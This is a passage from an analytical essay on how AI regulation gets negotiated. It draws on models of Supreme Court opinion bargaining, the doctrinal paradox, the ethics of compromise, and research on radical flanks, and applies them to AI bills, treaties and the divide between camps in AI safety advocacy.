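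Portfolio describes a simpler explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights as soon as they sign. Until they ratify, they must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but they don't have to carry it out. Ratification takes parliamentary time and legal work. It would also create a conference of the parties that could monitor countries and gradually develop shared expectations of what the treaty's vague wording requires. A government that likes that vagueness may not want to help create such a body.

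The convention postpones the argument, as the AI Act did, but has a weaker mechanism for ending the delay. The EU's lawmakers left the details to a code with a deadline and gave the Commission power to act if the drafters failed, whereas the convention's signatories can put off the argument indefinitely by not ratifying.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the next attempt in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech the Prime Minister's Office published on November 30, 2026. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

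The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which is a party to the Council of Europe convention. But the G20 works by consensus, so its most reluctant member limits how strict an agreement can be. A compact that all G20 members sign next year is therefore likely to be closer to a statement of principles than to a binding rule.

Britain could instead begin with a smaller group that accepts independent checks and let others join on those terms, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would suggest. That would probably produce a stricter text, but it might leave out a country where companies train frontier models. Under another design, suggested by Gilligan's argument, every member would report serious incidents, but only countries with frontier developers would have to arrange independent checks. Most governments would avoid the expensive duties, but the United States and China would still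 have to accept them.

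## How judges on one court agree on a rule

Judges who have taken on a case have less freedom than governments or legislatures, because one side has to win. A government can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, and a legislature that cannot agree on a bill can leave the law as it is. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court, like many appeal judges who sit in groups, both decide who wins and write an opinion that explains the result and sets a rule for later cases.

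Cameron and Kornhauser (2010), in *Modeling Collegial Courts (3)*, warn against treating a court with several judges as a small legislature. The court's rule must produce the announced result when the judges apply it to the facts of the case. Judges who agree about the winner may also disagree about the rule, so a majority can support the result even when no majority supports the reasons for it. Cameron and Kornhauser know of no legislature that separates a majority for the result from a majority for the reasons.

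In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a majority of the Supreme Court agreed on the result but not on the rule behind it. The justices ruled 8 to 1 that the armed forces could not make servicewomen prove that their husbands depended on them when servicemen received benefits for their wives automatically. Justice William Brennan wrote that courts should examine laws that treat the sexes differently as strictly as laws that discriminate by race, but only three other justices joined his opinion. Lewis Powell and two others agreed with the result but wanted to wait before deciding on Brennan's rule, because the states were considering an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. Sharron Frontiero won her benefits, but Brennan's rule was one vote short of a majority, so lower courts did not have to follow it.

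A justice who refuses to join an opinion can deny it a vote but can't preserve the status quo, as a senator can by helping to sustain a filibuster. If no opinion wins a majority, other judges have to work out what the decision means. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), they should follow the narrowest ground among the justices who supported the result, so a moderate can gain influence by refusing to join. In 1978, no other justice fully joined Justice Powell's opinion on race in university admissions, yet universities relied on it for 25 years.

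*Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* (Levmore, 2002) asks why courts require a majority for the result but accept less than a majority for the reasoning. Part of Levmore's answer is the risk of cycles, like the one among the three blocs in the federal preemption example, where every option lost to another. Votes on the reasoning can cycle because there may be many possible reasons for each result, whereas an appeal usually has only two possible results, too few for a cycle.

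### From the first vote to the published opinion

After hearing a case, the justices meet in private and take a first vote on who should win. If the chief justice is in the majority, the chief chooses who will write the opinion. Otherwise, the longest-serving justice in the majority chooses. The author then sends a draft to the other justices, who can respond in several ways:

- They can join the opinion, or ask for changes before deciding.
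- They can concur, which means agreeing about who should win but writing separately. Some concurring justices also join the main opinion, while others reject its reasoning.
- They can dissent, which means voting for the losing side.
- They can write a rival opinion and try to win a majority for it.

Justices can change sides after reading the drafts, until the Court announces its decision. When all nine take part, an opinion needs the support of five to set full precedent, even if more than five agree on who should win. An author therefore needs every vote in a 5–4 majority but can lose two in a 7–2 majority.

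### Where the rule lands

Suppose a nine-judge court must decide whether an AI developer took enough care before releasing a model. On a scale from 0 to 10, the developer's care rates 4. Each judge's ideal point is the least care that the judge thinks the law should require. Four judges are at 0, one is at 5 and four are at 7. The developer loses by 5 to 4, and the court's rule must require more than 4 to justify that result.

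The simplest prediction is that the court will adopt 5, the median judge's favorite rule, whoever writes the opinion. Black showed this for a committee where any member can make a proposal. If the draft says 7, the judge at 5 can threaten to join the other side unless the author lowers the number.

Lax and Cameron (2007), in *Bargaining and Opinion Assignment on the US Supreme Court*, explain why the author might still do better than that. Any justice may write a rival opinion, but writing a good one takes a lot of work. In a simplified version of their model, suppose a judge considers this work as bad as a loss of 1 point on the scale. An author at 7 drafts a rule at 5.5. A judge at 0 could win over the median judge with a rival opinion just above 4.5, but this would bring the rule slightly less than 1 point closer to 0, so it isn't worth the effort and the author gets 5.5. If the draft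 were any higher, a rival opinion could be worth writing.

In the full model, the author can move the rule closer to their own preference by writing a better opinion. Lower courts apply a clear and persuasive opinion more predictably, so the median judge will accept a less attractive rule in return. More extreme authors must put more effort into quality to keep their majority. More extreme opponents have more to gain from writing a rival opinion, so the author must move the rule closer to the middle.

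This model leaves out the judges' views about who should win. Carrubba, Friedman and colleagues (2012) argue in *Who Controls the Content of Supreme Court Opinions?* that these views weaken the median judge's threat to change sides. They describe a justice who thinks a death sentence is unfair but dislikes the draft opinion overturning it. Changing sides would mean voting to let the execution go ahead. A justice can also express disagreement with an opinion by concurring, which doesn't help the side the justice thinks should lose.

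Carrubba and colleagues therefore predict that the rule will land at the median of the judges who sign the opinion, which is 7 in the example. But all five votes are necessary, so if the judge at 5 would sign nothing above 6.5, the rule would be 6.5. If no rule can get five signatures, the author writes the rule they like best, but it does not become full precedent. The model assumes that no judge will vote for the side they think should lose. Carrubba and colleagues acknowledge this is an extreme case, but argue that the same pressure exists whenever judges care about the result at all.

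The example's ideal points come from *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts* (Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, 2021), which uses a scale from 0 to 1. In its model, only judges on the winning side bargain over the rule, but the rule needs the support of a majority of the whole court. With a 5–4 result, the opinion needs all five votes on the winning side, so the judge at 5 or any of the four judges at 7 can block it. If counteroffers are very easy to make, the judges settle on a compromise weighted by the number of judges on each side of it. With the measure of losses used in this example, the rule is (1 × 5 + 4 × 7) / 5 = 6.6. If counteroffers are hard to make, the opinion's author can move the rule toward their ideal point.

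| Model | Predicted rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the court | 5 | The median judge can change sides |
| Author's advantage, author at 7 | 5.5 in the simplified version | Rival opinions are costly to write |
| Median of the majority | 7, or the closest rule all five will sign | Judges won't change sides |
| Bargaining within the majority | 6.6 | All five must agree |

### Voting for the wrong side to improve the rule

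The four judges at 0 think the developer should win. If they vote that way, they have no say in the rule. If some of them vote against the developer, they lose nothing on the result, since it will lose anyway, and they can help to weaken the rule. The same calculation gives these outcomes:

| Judges at 0 who vote against the developer | Size of the majority | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.3 |
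| 2 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 5.0 |

The fourth judge makes the biggest difference. In a unanimous court, the rule needs only five of nine votes, and the judge at position 5 can form a majority with the four judges on either side.

Whether judges will do this depends on how much they dislike voting for the side they think should lose. Parameswaran and colleagues assume that judges dislike it more when the case is clear. In their example, a developer whose care rates 4 easily passes the test of the four judges who would require 0. All four dissent, and the rule is 6.6. If the developer's care rated only 1, the case would be closer for these judges, and all four would vote against the developer. The rule would then fall to 5. Judges may therefore vote unanimously even when they disagree deeply.

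In this model, the median judge is always on the winning side and in that sense decides who wins. But even the median judge may vote insincerely to help write the rule.

Legislators who oppose an AI bill can make a similar choice. An opponent who expects the bill to pass may offer to vote for it in exchange for a narrower text, because a no vote would not stop it.

### What votes and private papers reveal

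The models are hard to test because nobody can directly observe where an opinion lies on a scale. Carrubba and colleagues instead looked at when justices rejected the majority's reasoning. They analyzed 17,422 choices by justices in the majority about whether to concur during the Court's 1953 to 2005 terms. A justice at the median of the majority had a 4.7 percent chance of rejecting the opinion's reasoning in a concurrence, compared with 25.4 percent for a justice very far from that median. Distance from the majority's median predicted concurrences better than distance from the Court's median or from the opinion's author.

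This supports their model, but the test is indirect. A justice's distance from the majority's median had a 0.92 correlation with their distance from the Court's median, so only small differences in the data could separate the two theories.

Other researchers have estimated the positions of the opinions themselves. In *Locating Supreme Court Opinions in Doctrine Space*, Clark and Lauderdale did this using how later opinions cited earlier ones in search-and-seizure and religious freedom cases from 1953 to 2006. According to Carrubba and colleagues, the median justice in the majority was the best predictor of these positions too. Cape and Kastellec used later decisions that treated a precedent negatively. They found that theories based on a median justice did much better than those based on the opinion's author, and most of the evidence favored the majority's median.

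Two studies suggest that an opinion's author has more influence over it than the Court's median justice. Bonneau, Hammond and colleagues (2007) examined the Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger, from 1969 to 1986, and found substantial evidence that both the median justice and the author influenced opinions, but more evidence for the author's influence. Cameron, Park and Beim, in *Shaping Supreme Court Policy Through Appointments*, compared Potter Stewart with Sandra Day O'Connor, who replaced him in 1981. O'Connor's majority opinions were more conservative than Stewart's, and neither justice's opinions were at the Court's median.

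The prediction that the median justice gets their favorite rule is therefore the weakest. If the Supreme Court upheld a state AI law by 5 to 4, the opinion would probably give states more room to regulate than the median justice wanted. How much more might depend on which justice wrote it.

Justices' private papers give a closer view of the bargaining because they include draft opinions, memos and notes of the first vote. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck used such records in a 1996 article on the Burger Court. They found that justices changed about 7.5 percent of their votes between the first vote and the published decision, and that at least one justice changed sides in more than a third of the cases. Most votes were stable, but a justice writing for a five-vote majority had good reason to worry about losing one.

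In *Crafting Law on the Supreme Court* (2000), Maltzman, Wahlbeck and James Spriggs report that before joining an opinion, justices may suggest changes, say they will wait to see what others write, or threaten not to join. The book also examines how Chief Justice Burger assigned opinions. Lax and Cameron note that, contrary to the book's predictions, Burger tended not to assign opinions to himself and gave less important cases to justices who disagreed with him. They explain both patterns by self-interest. A chief justice who lets a like-minded colleague write gets much the same rule without doing the work, and giving minor cases to opponents leaves allies more time for major ones.

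Lee Epstein and Jack Knight's *The Choices Justices Make* (1998), also based on justices' papers, begins with *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Brennan still wanted the strict test that had won only four votes in *Frontiero*, but he wrote a middle test instead, under which a law that treats the sexes differently must substantially further an important public purpose. This time a majority joined him, and the middle test became the standard courts apply.

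Brennan's compromise resembles accepting a weaker AI bill, but he had already tried for the stronger rule and knew it was one vote short. Advocates who have never forced a vote on requiring government approval of AI models know less about whether they are giving up a rule that could have passed.

The papers are an incomplete record because justices also talk in person. A justice who changed a vote may have been persuaded by a colleague rather than bargained with them.

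### When the reasons and the result disagree

Judges can disagree in a way that leaves no consistent group decision. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager give the example of three judges deciding a contract dispute. The defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
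| Judge C | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. The defendant loses if the judges vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, but wins by 2 to 1 if they vote on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group should follow its majority on the reasons. Kornhauser and Sager reply that this is sometimes a poor way to find the truth. Suppose Judge A is 60 percent sure that there was a contract and 60 percent sure that the defendant broke it. If the two issues are independent, A should be only 36 percent sure of both. All three judges would then doubt that the defendant was liable, yet the court would still find the defendant liable if it voted issue by issue. Kornhauser and Sager add that civil trials do not seem to combine probabilities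 this way, so a court might not accept the calculation.

It is also unclear what counts as a reason. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a community in which one third of the members want to ease abortion restrictions for the sake of equality, one third for the sake of autonomy, and the rest oppose any change. Neither reason has majority support, but two thirds firmly believe the restrictions are unjust. That shared belief may be a better basis for a decision than either reason. Members of an AI coalition can likewise agree to require government approval of new models even if some fear biological weapons and others fear loss of control.

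Kornhauser and Sager reject any fixed rule for courts and recommend that the judges first vote on which method to use in the case. This could help if judges choose a method because it suits the question. But if they choose it for the result it will produce, Judges B and C will vote to decide the contract case as a whole, and the extra vote won't change the result.

The paradox arose in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), a murder case in which the state's supreme court had ordered a new trial because of a coerced confession. Five justices agreed that the confession was coerced. A different five said that using a coerced confession did not require a new trial if the error was harmless, and a third five said this error was not harmless. Together, these answers required a new trial, but only four justices would have ordered one based on their own answers to all three questions.

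Justice Anthony Kennedy provided the fifth vote. He did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's view that it was. Parameswaran and colleagues treat this as a strategic vote that let him influence the rule on harmless errors. Kennedy wrote in his opinion that he did it because the Arizona court needed clear instructions in a death penalty case. A judge who sincerely believed in deciding each issue separately would have voted the same way, so we cannot tell from the vote alone which explanation is right.

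### *Brown v. Board of Education* and the price of unanimity

On May 17, 1954, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. Five votes would have set the precedent, but Chief Justice Earl Warren wanted all nine because he expected fierce resistance in the South, where officials could have used a dissent to justify disobeying the decision.

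Warren had joined the Court only the previous October, after the death of Chief Justice Fred Vinson. He delayed the first vote so that the justices could discuss the case without committing themselves. He then wrote a short opinion that avoided accusing the South and left the remedy for another round of argument.

The last holdout was Stanley Reed, a justice from Kentucky. In *Simple Justice* (1975), Richard Kluger reports the recollections of Reed's law clerk, who believed that Reed had asked only that the Court let the states end segregation gradually in return for his vote.

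The Court announced the remedy in a second unanimous decision on May 31, 1955. It set no deadline, but told federal trial judges to require a "prompt and reasonable start" and see that schools admitted Black students "with all deliberate speed." In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The Court did not demand immediate desegregation until 1969.

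On one reading, Warren won the last votes for a strong principle by accepting a weak remedy, so the Court was unanimous but Black children in the South waited years longer for desegregated schools.

Some historians doubt that unanimity explains the delay. Mark Tushnet and Katya Lezin argued in 1991, using the justices' notes, that the Court was less divided in 1952 than some justices later claimed. If a majority against segregation was already secure, Warren did not need to weaken the remedy to get the ruling. In *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), Michael Klarman emphasizes the justices' fear of violence and of issuing orders they could not enforce. Hugo Black firmly opposed segregation but favored a limited remedy in 1955 because of these fears. The federal government had also suggested a gradual transition in 1952, before Warren joined the Court.

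These facts weaken the claim that Reed's vote caused the delay, since justices whom Warren did not need to win over supported a gradual remedy. They do not rule out a bargain, because a promise is easy to make when most of the Court already wants to keep it.

A stricter order might not have worked much faster. Gerald Rosenberg argues in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that southern schools changed little until Congress and the executive branch acted. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and integration then increased quickly. But a firm deadline in 1955 would at least have given local judges less excuse to accept delay.

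Extra votes are worth more when the losing side is likely to resist. If everyone will obey the decision anyway, a court gains little from turning five votes into nine, so the judge writing the opinion should not weaken the rule much to win the other four.

### Commissions that decide cases

Parameswaran and colleagues say their model also fits American regulatory commissions, which often decide a case and explain the rule behind it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats and can hear some cases against companies itself. Suppose it had to decide whether a developer misled the public about its safety plan. The result would affect one company, but every other developer could learn from the commission's reasons what it could safely promise. A commissioner who wanted to clear the developer but expected to lose might join the majority against it to narrow the rule.

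The doctrinal paradox can also arise when three commissioners must decide whether an AI incident was serious enough to report and whether the developer reported it late. If they vote on each question separately, they will find a violation at least as often as if they vote on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager credit the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with showing that voting on each question is better at avoiding missed violations but worse at avoiding false ones. A commission that worried more about missing a dangerous violation would therefore have a reason to vote on each question separately.

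Disagreement about reasons can do more harm to a commission than to the Supreme Court. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), federal courts have judged an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave, not on better ones it might have given. Three commissioners who agree on a penalty but not on why the company deserves it may therefore lose on appeal.

A commissioner in the minority may have some influence even without a deciding vote. *Left, Right, and Center* (Spitzer and Talley, 2011) reviews evidence from three-judge panels that hear challenges to federal agencies. In one study of 170 cases, panels of judges from a single party accepted 33 percent of agency decisions that went against their politics, while panels with judges from both parties accepted 62 percent. Spitzer and Talley suggest that a judge who expects to be outvoted has more reason to do extra research, which may change the others'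 minds. Another explanation is that the minority judge can threaten to write a dissent that exposes a weak legal argument.

Either kind of influence could matter on an AI commission, where one member with good technical evidence might change a decision. But both require a minority member, and in March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democrats on the FTC. Supreme Court justices can normally stay until they die or choose to retire, so they have less reason than commissioners to fear the president when they dissent.

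Commissions differ from courts in other ways. Many can write a general regulation without waiting for a case, so the facts of one dispute do not limit the rule. The chair often controls the staff and the agenda, while a chief justice cannot stop a colleague from writing a rival opinion. Federal law requires many commissions to hold most of their meetings in public, though they can close meetings about individual cases. A single official who decides alone does not need to bargain this way, as would be true of the Secretary of Commerce under the emergency powers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

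Courts differ from legislatures most in what members can offer one another. The sponsor of an AI bill can win a member's vote by offering a laboratory or support for another bill, without weakening the safety rule. Judges cannot offer money or openly promise a vote in one case for a vote in another. Commissioners have more room to bargain over regulations and priorities, but they are also supposed to decide each case on its own facts. Judges who need another vote must usually change the wording, scope or timing of the rule itself to get it.

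## What principled refusal does to the bargain

An advocacy group or a legislator, unlike a judge, can refuse to support any rule weaker than the one they want, even if they think it is better than no rule.

People refuse for several reasons. Someone who believes that companies have no right to gamble with other people's lives may not want their name on a law that lets the gamble continue, whatever else the law achieves. Others worry about honesty, because if a safety group praises a disclosure law, the public may conclude that disclosure is enough when the group does not believe it is. A group may also have promised its allies that it would hold out. The groups that refused the federal draft of June 2026 had made that promise. An endorsement can also make a bad system seem legitimate, for instance by suggesting that AI companies are fit to write their own safety rules.

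If praise for a weak law misleads the public and delays a stronger one, that delay counts in the two-period calculation like any other delay. Apart from such effects, the principled actor also loses something from the endorsement itself, and scholars disagree about how much that loss should count.

### May a judge vote for a rule they think is wrong?

Judges are a hard case because their job is to say what the law is. In *Strategic Voting on Multimember Courts*, Caminker (2000) asks when a Supreme Court justice may properly vote against their own view. Justices often do so to create a majority or unanimous opinion, since a divided court leaves the law unclear. Caminker thinks lawyers generally accept this. Lawyers disagree more about a justice who votes insincerely to get a better rule.

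Whether such a vote is worthwhile depends on how bad each possible rule would be. Caminker suggests that a justice consider the stakes, how far the rule is from the right one, whether people can avoid its effects, how many later cases it will govern, and how sure the justice is.

Caminker gives two reasons it could have made sense for Justice Brennan to settle for the middle test for sex discrimination in *Craig v. Boren*. If the Court had split three ways, the middle test would have been a weak precedent, and a more conservative Court might later have replaced it with the weakest test. Alternatively, Justice Powell, who wanted the middle test, might have joined the justices who wanted the weakest test because he cared more about having a majority opinion.

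Suppose Brennan counted the middle test as an error of 2 and the weakest as an error of 8, and a sincere vote had a probability *w* of leading to the weakest test and otherwise led to the middle one. His expected error was then 2 + 6*w* if he voted sincerely and 2 if he compromised. If he didn't mind voting insincerely, he should have compromised at any risk, however small. If he counted voting against his own view as an additional error of 3, he should have compromised only if *w* was above one half.

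One objection to strategic voting is that the judge usually publishes reasons other than the real ones, which nobody can then check. Caminker replies that a strict duty of candor would also forbid practices most lawyers accept, such as hiding doubts to make an opinion unanimous. Justice Reed would have broken that duty if he kept doubts to himself in *Brown*.

Vote trading raises a harder problem. In Caminker's example, one justice cares most about a death penalty case and another about a police search case. Each is on the losing side of a 5–4 vote in the case they care about, so each agrees to switch votes in the case the other cares about. Both think the trade improves the law. But a party who would have won the search case now loses it because of a death penalty case that their lawyer had no chance to discuss. Caminker believes explicit trades rarely or never happen, though he is not convinced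 that any single objection justifies the rule against them.

The objection about candor has less force against an advocacy group, which can say openly that a law is too weak and that it supports the law anyway. Representative Mabrey did this in Colorado when he called SB 189 "nowhere near enough" and voted for it. Honesty is therefore a better reason to explain an endorsement than to withhold one, although the public may hear about the endorsement and miss the explanation.

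### The case for compromise in government

Gutmann and Thompson (2010) argue that American politicians too often refuse to compromise. Their main example of a good compromise is the 1986 tax reform. Democrats accepted a cut in the top tax rate from 50 to 28 percent in order to end loopholes for the wealthy, and Republicans gave up $30 billion a year in deductions to get lower rates. The law fell well short of the principles its supporters had invoked, yet most people considered it a large improvement.

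A general reluctance to compromise favors the status quo, even one that everyone dislikes. The status quo can also get worse while politicians hold out. *Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson urge compromise in U.S. politics* (Harvard Magazine, 2012), an extract from their later book, points out that refusing to raise the federal debt ceiling in 2011 would not have left the economy unchanged. Refusing to compromise on an AI law would not keep things as they are either, because companies will keep training more capable models whether or not a law passes.

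Gutmann and Thompson think campaigns, protests and social movements need people who stand on principle, and that the trouble starts when politicians govern as if they were still campaigning. This suggests a division of labor in which a safety group demands government approval of new models and a friendly legislator settles for what can pass. It works only if the group does not punish the legislator for settling, which is why the advertisements against Representative Trahan worried Leicht.

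The best objection to a general preference for compromise is that it cannot tell an advocate what to do about a particular bill. Gutmann and Thompson concede that some compromises that improve on the status quo will block further progress or set a dangerous precedent. A reputation for compromise can also hurt an advocate. Gutmann and Thompson say that candidates should not announce concessions before their opponents have offered anything, and the same advice applies to an advocacy group whose endorsement a sponsor wants.

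### Compromises to refuse at any cost

Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a lecture on his book of that name, defends most political compromises, including many shabby ones. But he argues that, whatever the consequences, people should refuse "rotten" compromises, which set up or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. Such a regime, he says, denies that its victims are human and so attacks the basis of morality.

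Margalit considers the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, a rotten compromise mainly because Hitler was the other party. He considers the US Constitution's compromise over slavery rotten because of its content, which included a duty to return people who had escaped. He thinks it is fair to hold the founders responsible because abolition was already a real option in their time.

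Gutmann and Thompson object that Margalit does not keep to his own rule. He would accept cruelty and humiliation for a generation if this led to much less of both in the long run. They think any absolute rule will have this problem, because refusing a deal can sometimes prolong the evil that the rule forbids. A reviewer in Commonweal sees another ambiguity, since Margalit considers a compromise with Stalin more acceptable than one with Hitler although both ran inhuman regimes.

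None of the AI laws and bills discussed so far comes close to being rotten in this sense. Someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone has a very strong reason to want a strict law. But a disclosure law does not create that danger, so Margalit's argument gives them no reason to reject it.

He also argues that compromise recognizes the other side as a legitimate partner, which is sometimes a bigger concession than anything in the text of the agreement. Advocates who think no company should build superintelligence may therefore hesitate to negotiate over how companies should build it.

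A principled actor can also accept a compromise while recognizing that it involves a moral wrong. *political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) discusses such "dirty" compromises, which people ought to make despite the wrong. On this view, the actor's loss is real but can be worth bearing, and the actor can weigh it along with the effects of the rule.

### What a refusal is worth

As before, suppose a principled bloc at 9 loses 3 by endorsing any compromise. With the status quo at 1, the weakest rule it will accept is 4.

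A proposer at 3 needs this bloc's votes. It would like to pass 3 but prefers 4 to no law, so it offers 4. A bloc at 9 without this principle would have accepted 3, so the bloc's refusal to accept 3 makes the rule one point stricter.

Now suppose a bloc whose ideal point is 2 can supply the votes instead. It accepts 3, which is as far from 2 as the status quo is. The proposer passes 3 with its help, and the rule is one point weaker than when the proposer needed the principled bloc.

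In that example, the principled bloc would have got 3 even if it had been flexible, so its refusal made no difference. Refusal weakens the rule if the replacement wants less. A replacement bloc at 1.75, for example, accepts nothing above 2.5. The proposer prefers 2.5 to 4 because 2.5 is closer to 3, so the rule ends up half a point weaker than if the principled bloc, at 9, had been willing to endorse 3.

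| Bloc at 9 loses this much by endorsing | Other votes on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3 |
| 3 | None | 4 |
| 5 | None | 1 (no law) |
| 3 | Bloc at 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Bloc at 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 0 | Bloc at 1.75 | 3 |

A bloc that refuses a compromise gets a larger concession only when the proposer needs its votes and cannot replace them. Even then, the proposer will concede only so much. Suppose a bloc that loses 5 by endorsing a compromise would need a rule at 6, but the proposer would rather have no law than anything above 5. The two sides cannot agree, so no law passes.

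A flexible bloc may pretend to be principled in order to get 4. Let *r* be the probability that the proposer can turn to the bloc at 1.75 instead. If the flexible bloc holds out, it gains 1 when the proposer can't replace it and loses 0.5 when the proposer can, so bluffing is worthwhile if *r* is below two thirds. Sponsors have reason to suspect such bluffs, so a group with a record of walking away from deals is more convincing.

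When the principled bloc does get its rule at 4, it loses 5 from the rule and 3 from endorsing it, for a total of 8, the same as it would have lost with no law. People who want a strict rule and don't mind endorsing a compromise are the ones who benefit. If someone else passes a rule at 3, the principled bloc loses only 6, so it is better off when others compromise and may privately hope that they will.

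In the Senate that meets in January 2027, the sponsor of an AI bill will need four Republican votes even if every Democrat supports it. If five Democrats refuse because the bill is too weak, the sponsor can strengthen it and risk losing some of the four Republicans, or look for five more Republicans, who would probably want it weaker. The five Democrats' refusal leads to a stronger bill only if strengthening it is easier for the sponsor than finding five more Republicans.

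An advocacy group's support is usually easier to replace than a senator's. When Americans for Responsible Innovation demanded further changes to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the bill's sponsors could still cite Public Knowledge's support.

### Refusing to keep an issue alive

Some politicians refuse half-measures even when they have no principled objection to them. John Gilmour's 1995 book *Strategic Disagreement* describes how a politician may turn down a partial gain because agreement would take away a campaign issue, blur the difference between the parties or anger supporters who expect more.

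A politician at 9 on the scale who values having the issue to campaign on at 3 also needs a rule of at least 4, so a sponsor cannot tell this politician from the principled bloc by looking at one refusal. But a campaign issue usually loses value after the election, while a principle does not, so a sponsor who suspects strategic disagreement may do well to try again later.

The history of national health insurance shows the risk of holding out for a better deal. In 1974, Senator Edward Kennedy backed a compromise that moved toward President Nixon's plan. Labor unions opposed it, partly because they expected the November elections to produce a friendlier Congress. They got one, but Congress passed no comprehensive health reform until 2010. The AI safety groups that held out in June 2026 took a similar risk.

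### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A group that never endorses a compromise might still help the people who negotiate one. Researchers use the term "radical flank" for a group whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. Such a group might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or it might discredit everyone associated with the cause.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, so some participants read about a group with radical demands and peaceful tactics, and others about a group with moderate demands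 and radical tactics.

In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical demand was to end all use of animals for food, and the moderate demand was to improve factory farms. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. In the second experiment, on climate change, the radical group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year or attacked oil companies' property.

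Reading about radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, which used a different scale. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. If we picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had not, the first would rate the moderates higher roughly 54 percent of the time.

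Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand cut that group's support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. The moderate group became a little more popular, but there was no sign that support for its cause grew. The radical tactics left opinion on wider questions about animals unchanged in the first experiment and did not reduce support for climate policies in the second.

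Later experiments have given mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the British study, of 485 people, a violent flank raised support for peaceful campaigners by half a standard deviation. In the American study, of 455 people, the rise was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant, though it was significant among people who already sympathized with the cause.

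Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). With so small a sample, this result makes an effect of 0.5 unlikely in that population but doesn't rule out one of 0.14. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* also found no benefit to moderates, and found that extreme tactics lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, one with 178 Australian students and one with 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement.

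Evidence from real protests has similar gaps. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, support for Friends of the Earth in Britain rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent around a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. The fund finances advocacy and has a stake in the question, and comparing polls from before and after the protests cannot rule out other causes.

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, with coverage of the moderate Fridays for Future. In the month after coverage of Last Generation increased, articles became more favorable to the moderates than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Comments also became more favorable at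 left-leaning outlets, but less favorable at right-leaning ones. These patterns did not appear over longer periods.

A radical flank that pleases one party's readers and annoys the other's would be poorly suited to passing a federal AI law in 2027, when the pivotal senator is likely to be a Republican.

### Two camps in AI safety

The AI safety movement has its own division between moderate and maximal groups. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls them Camp A and Camp B in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He says Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants a responsible company or country to build it first, while Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it.

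Tegmark says that members of both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The camps split over a second statement, in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

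He also argues that the camps want different laws. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts approve them.

The replies to Tegmark's post raise several objections:

- Dividing people into two sides may harden a split that is still fluid, and leaves out those who want to pursue both alignment research and a halt to the race.
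- A commenter who works at OpenAI supports regulation but finds the statement too vague to become law, since nobody agrees on what superintelligence is. This commenter also fears that a prohibition would push development into secrecy.
- Another critic accuses Camp B of having no political plan for an international ban, and would take it more seriously if it proposed something like existing nuclear arms agreements.
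- A signer of the 2023 statement rejects the condition about public support, pointing out that seatbelt laws and the smallpox vaccine were once unpopular.

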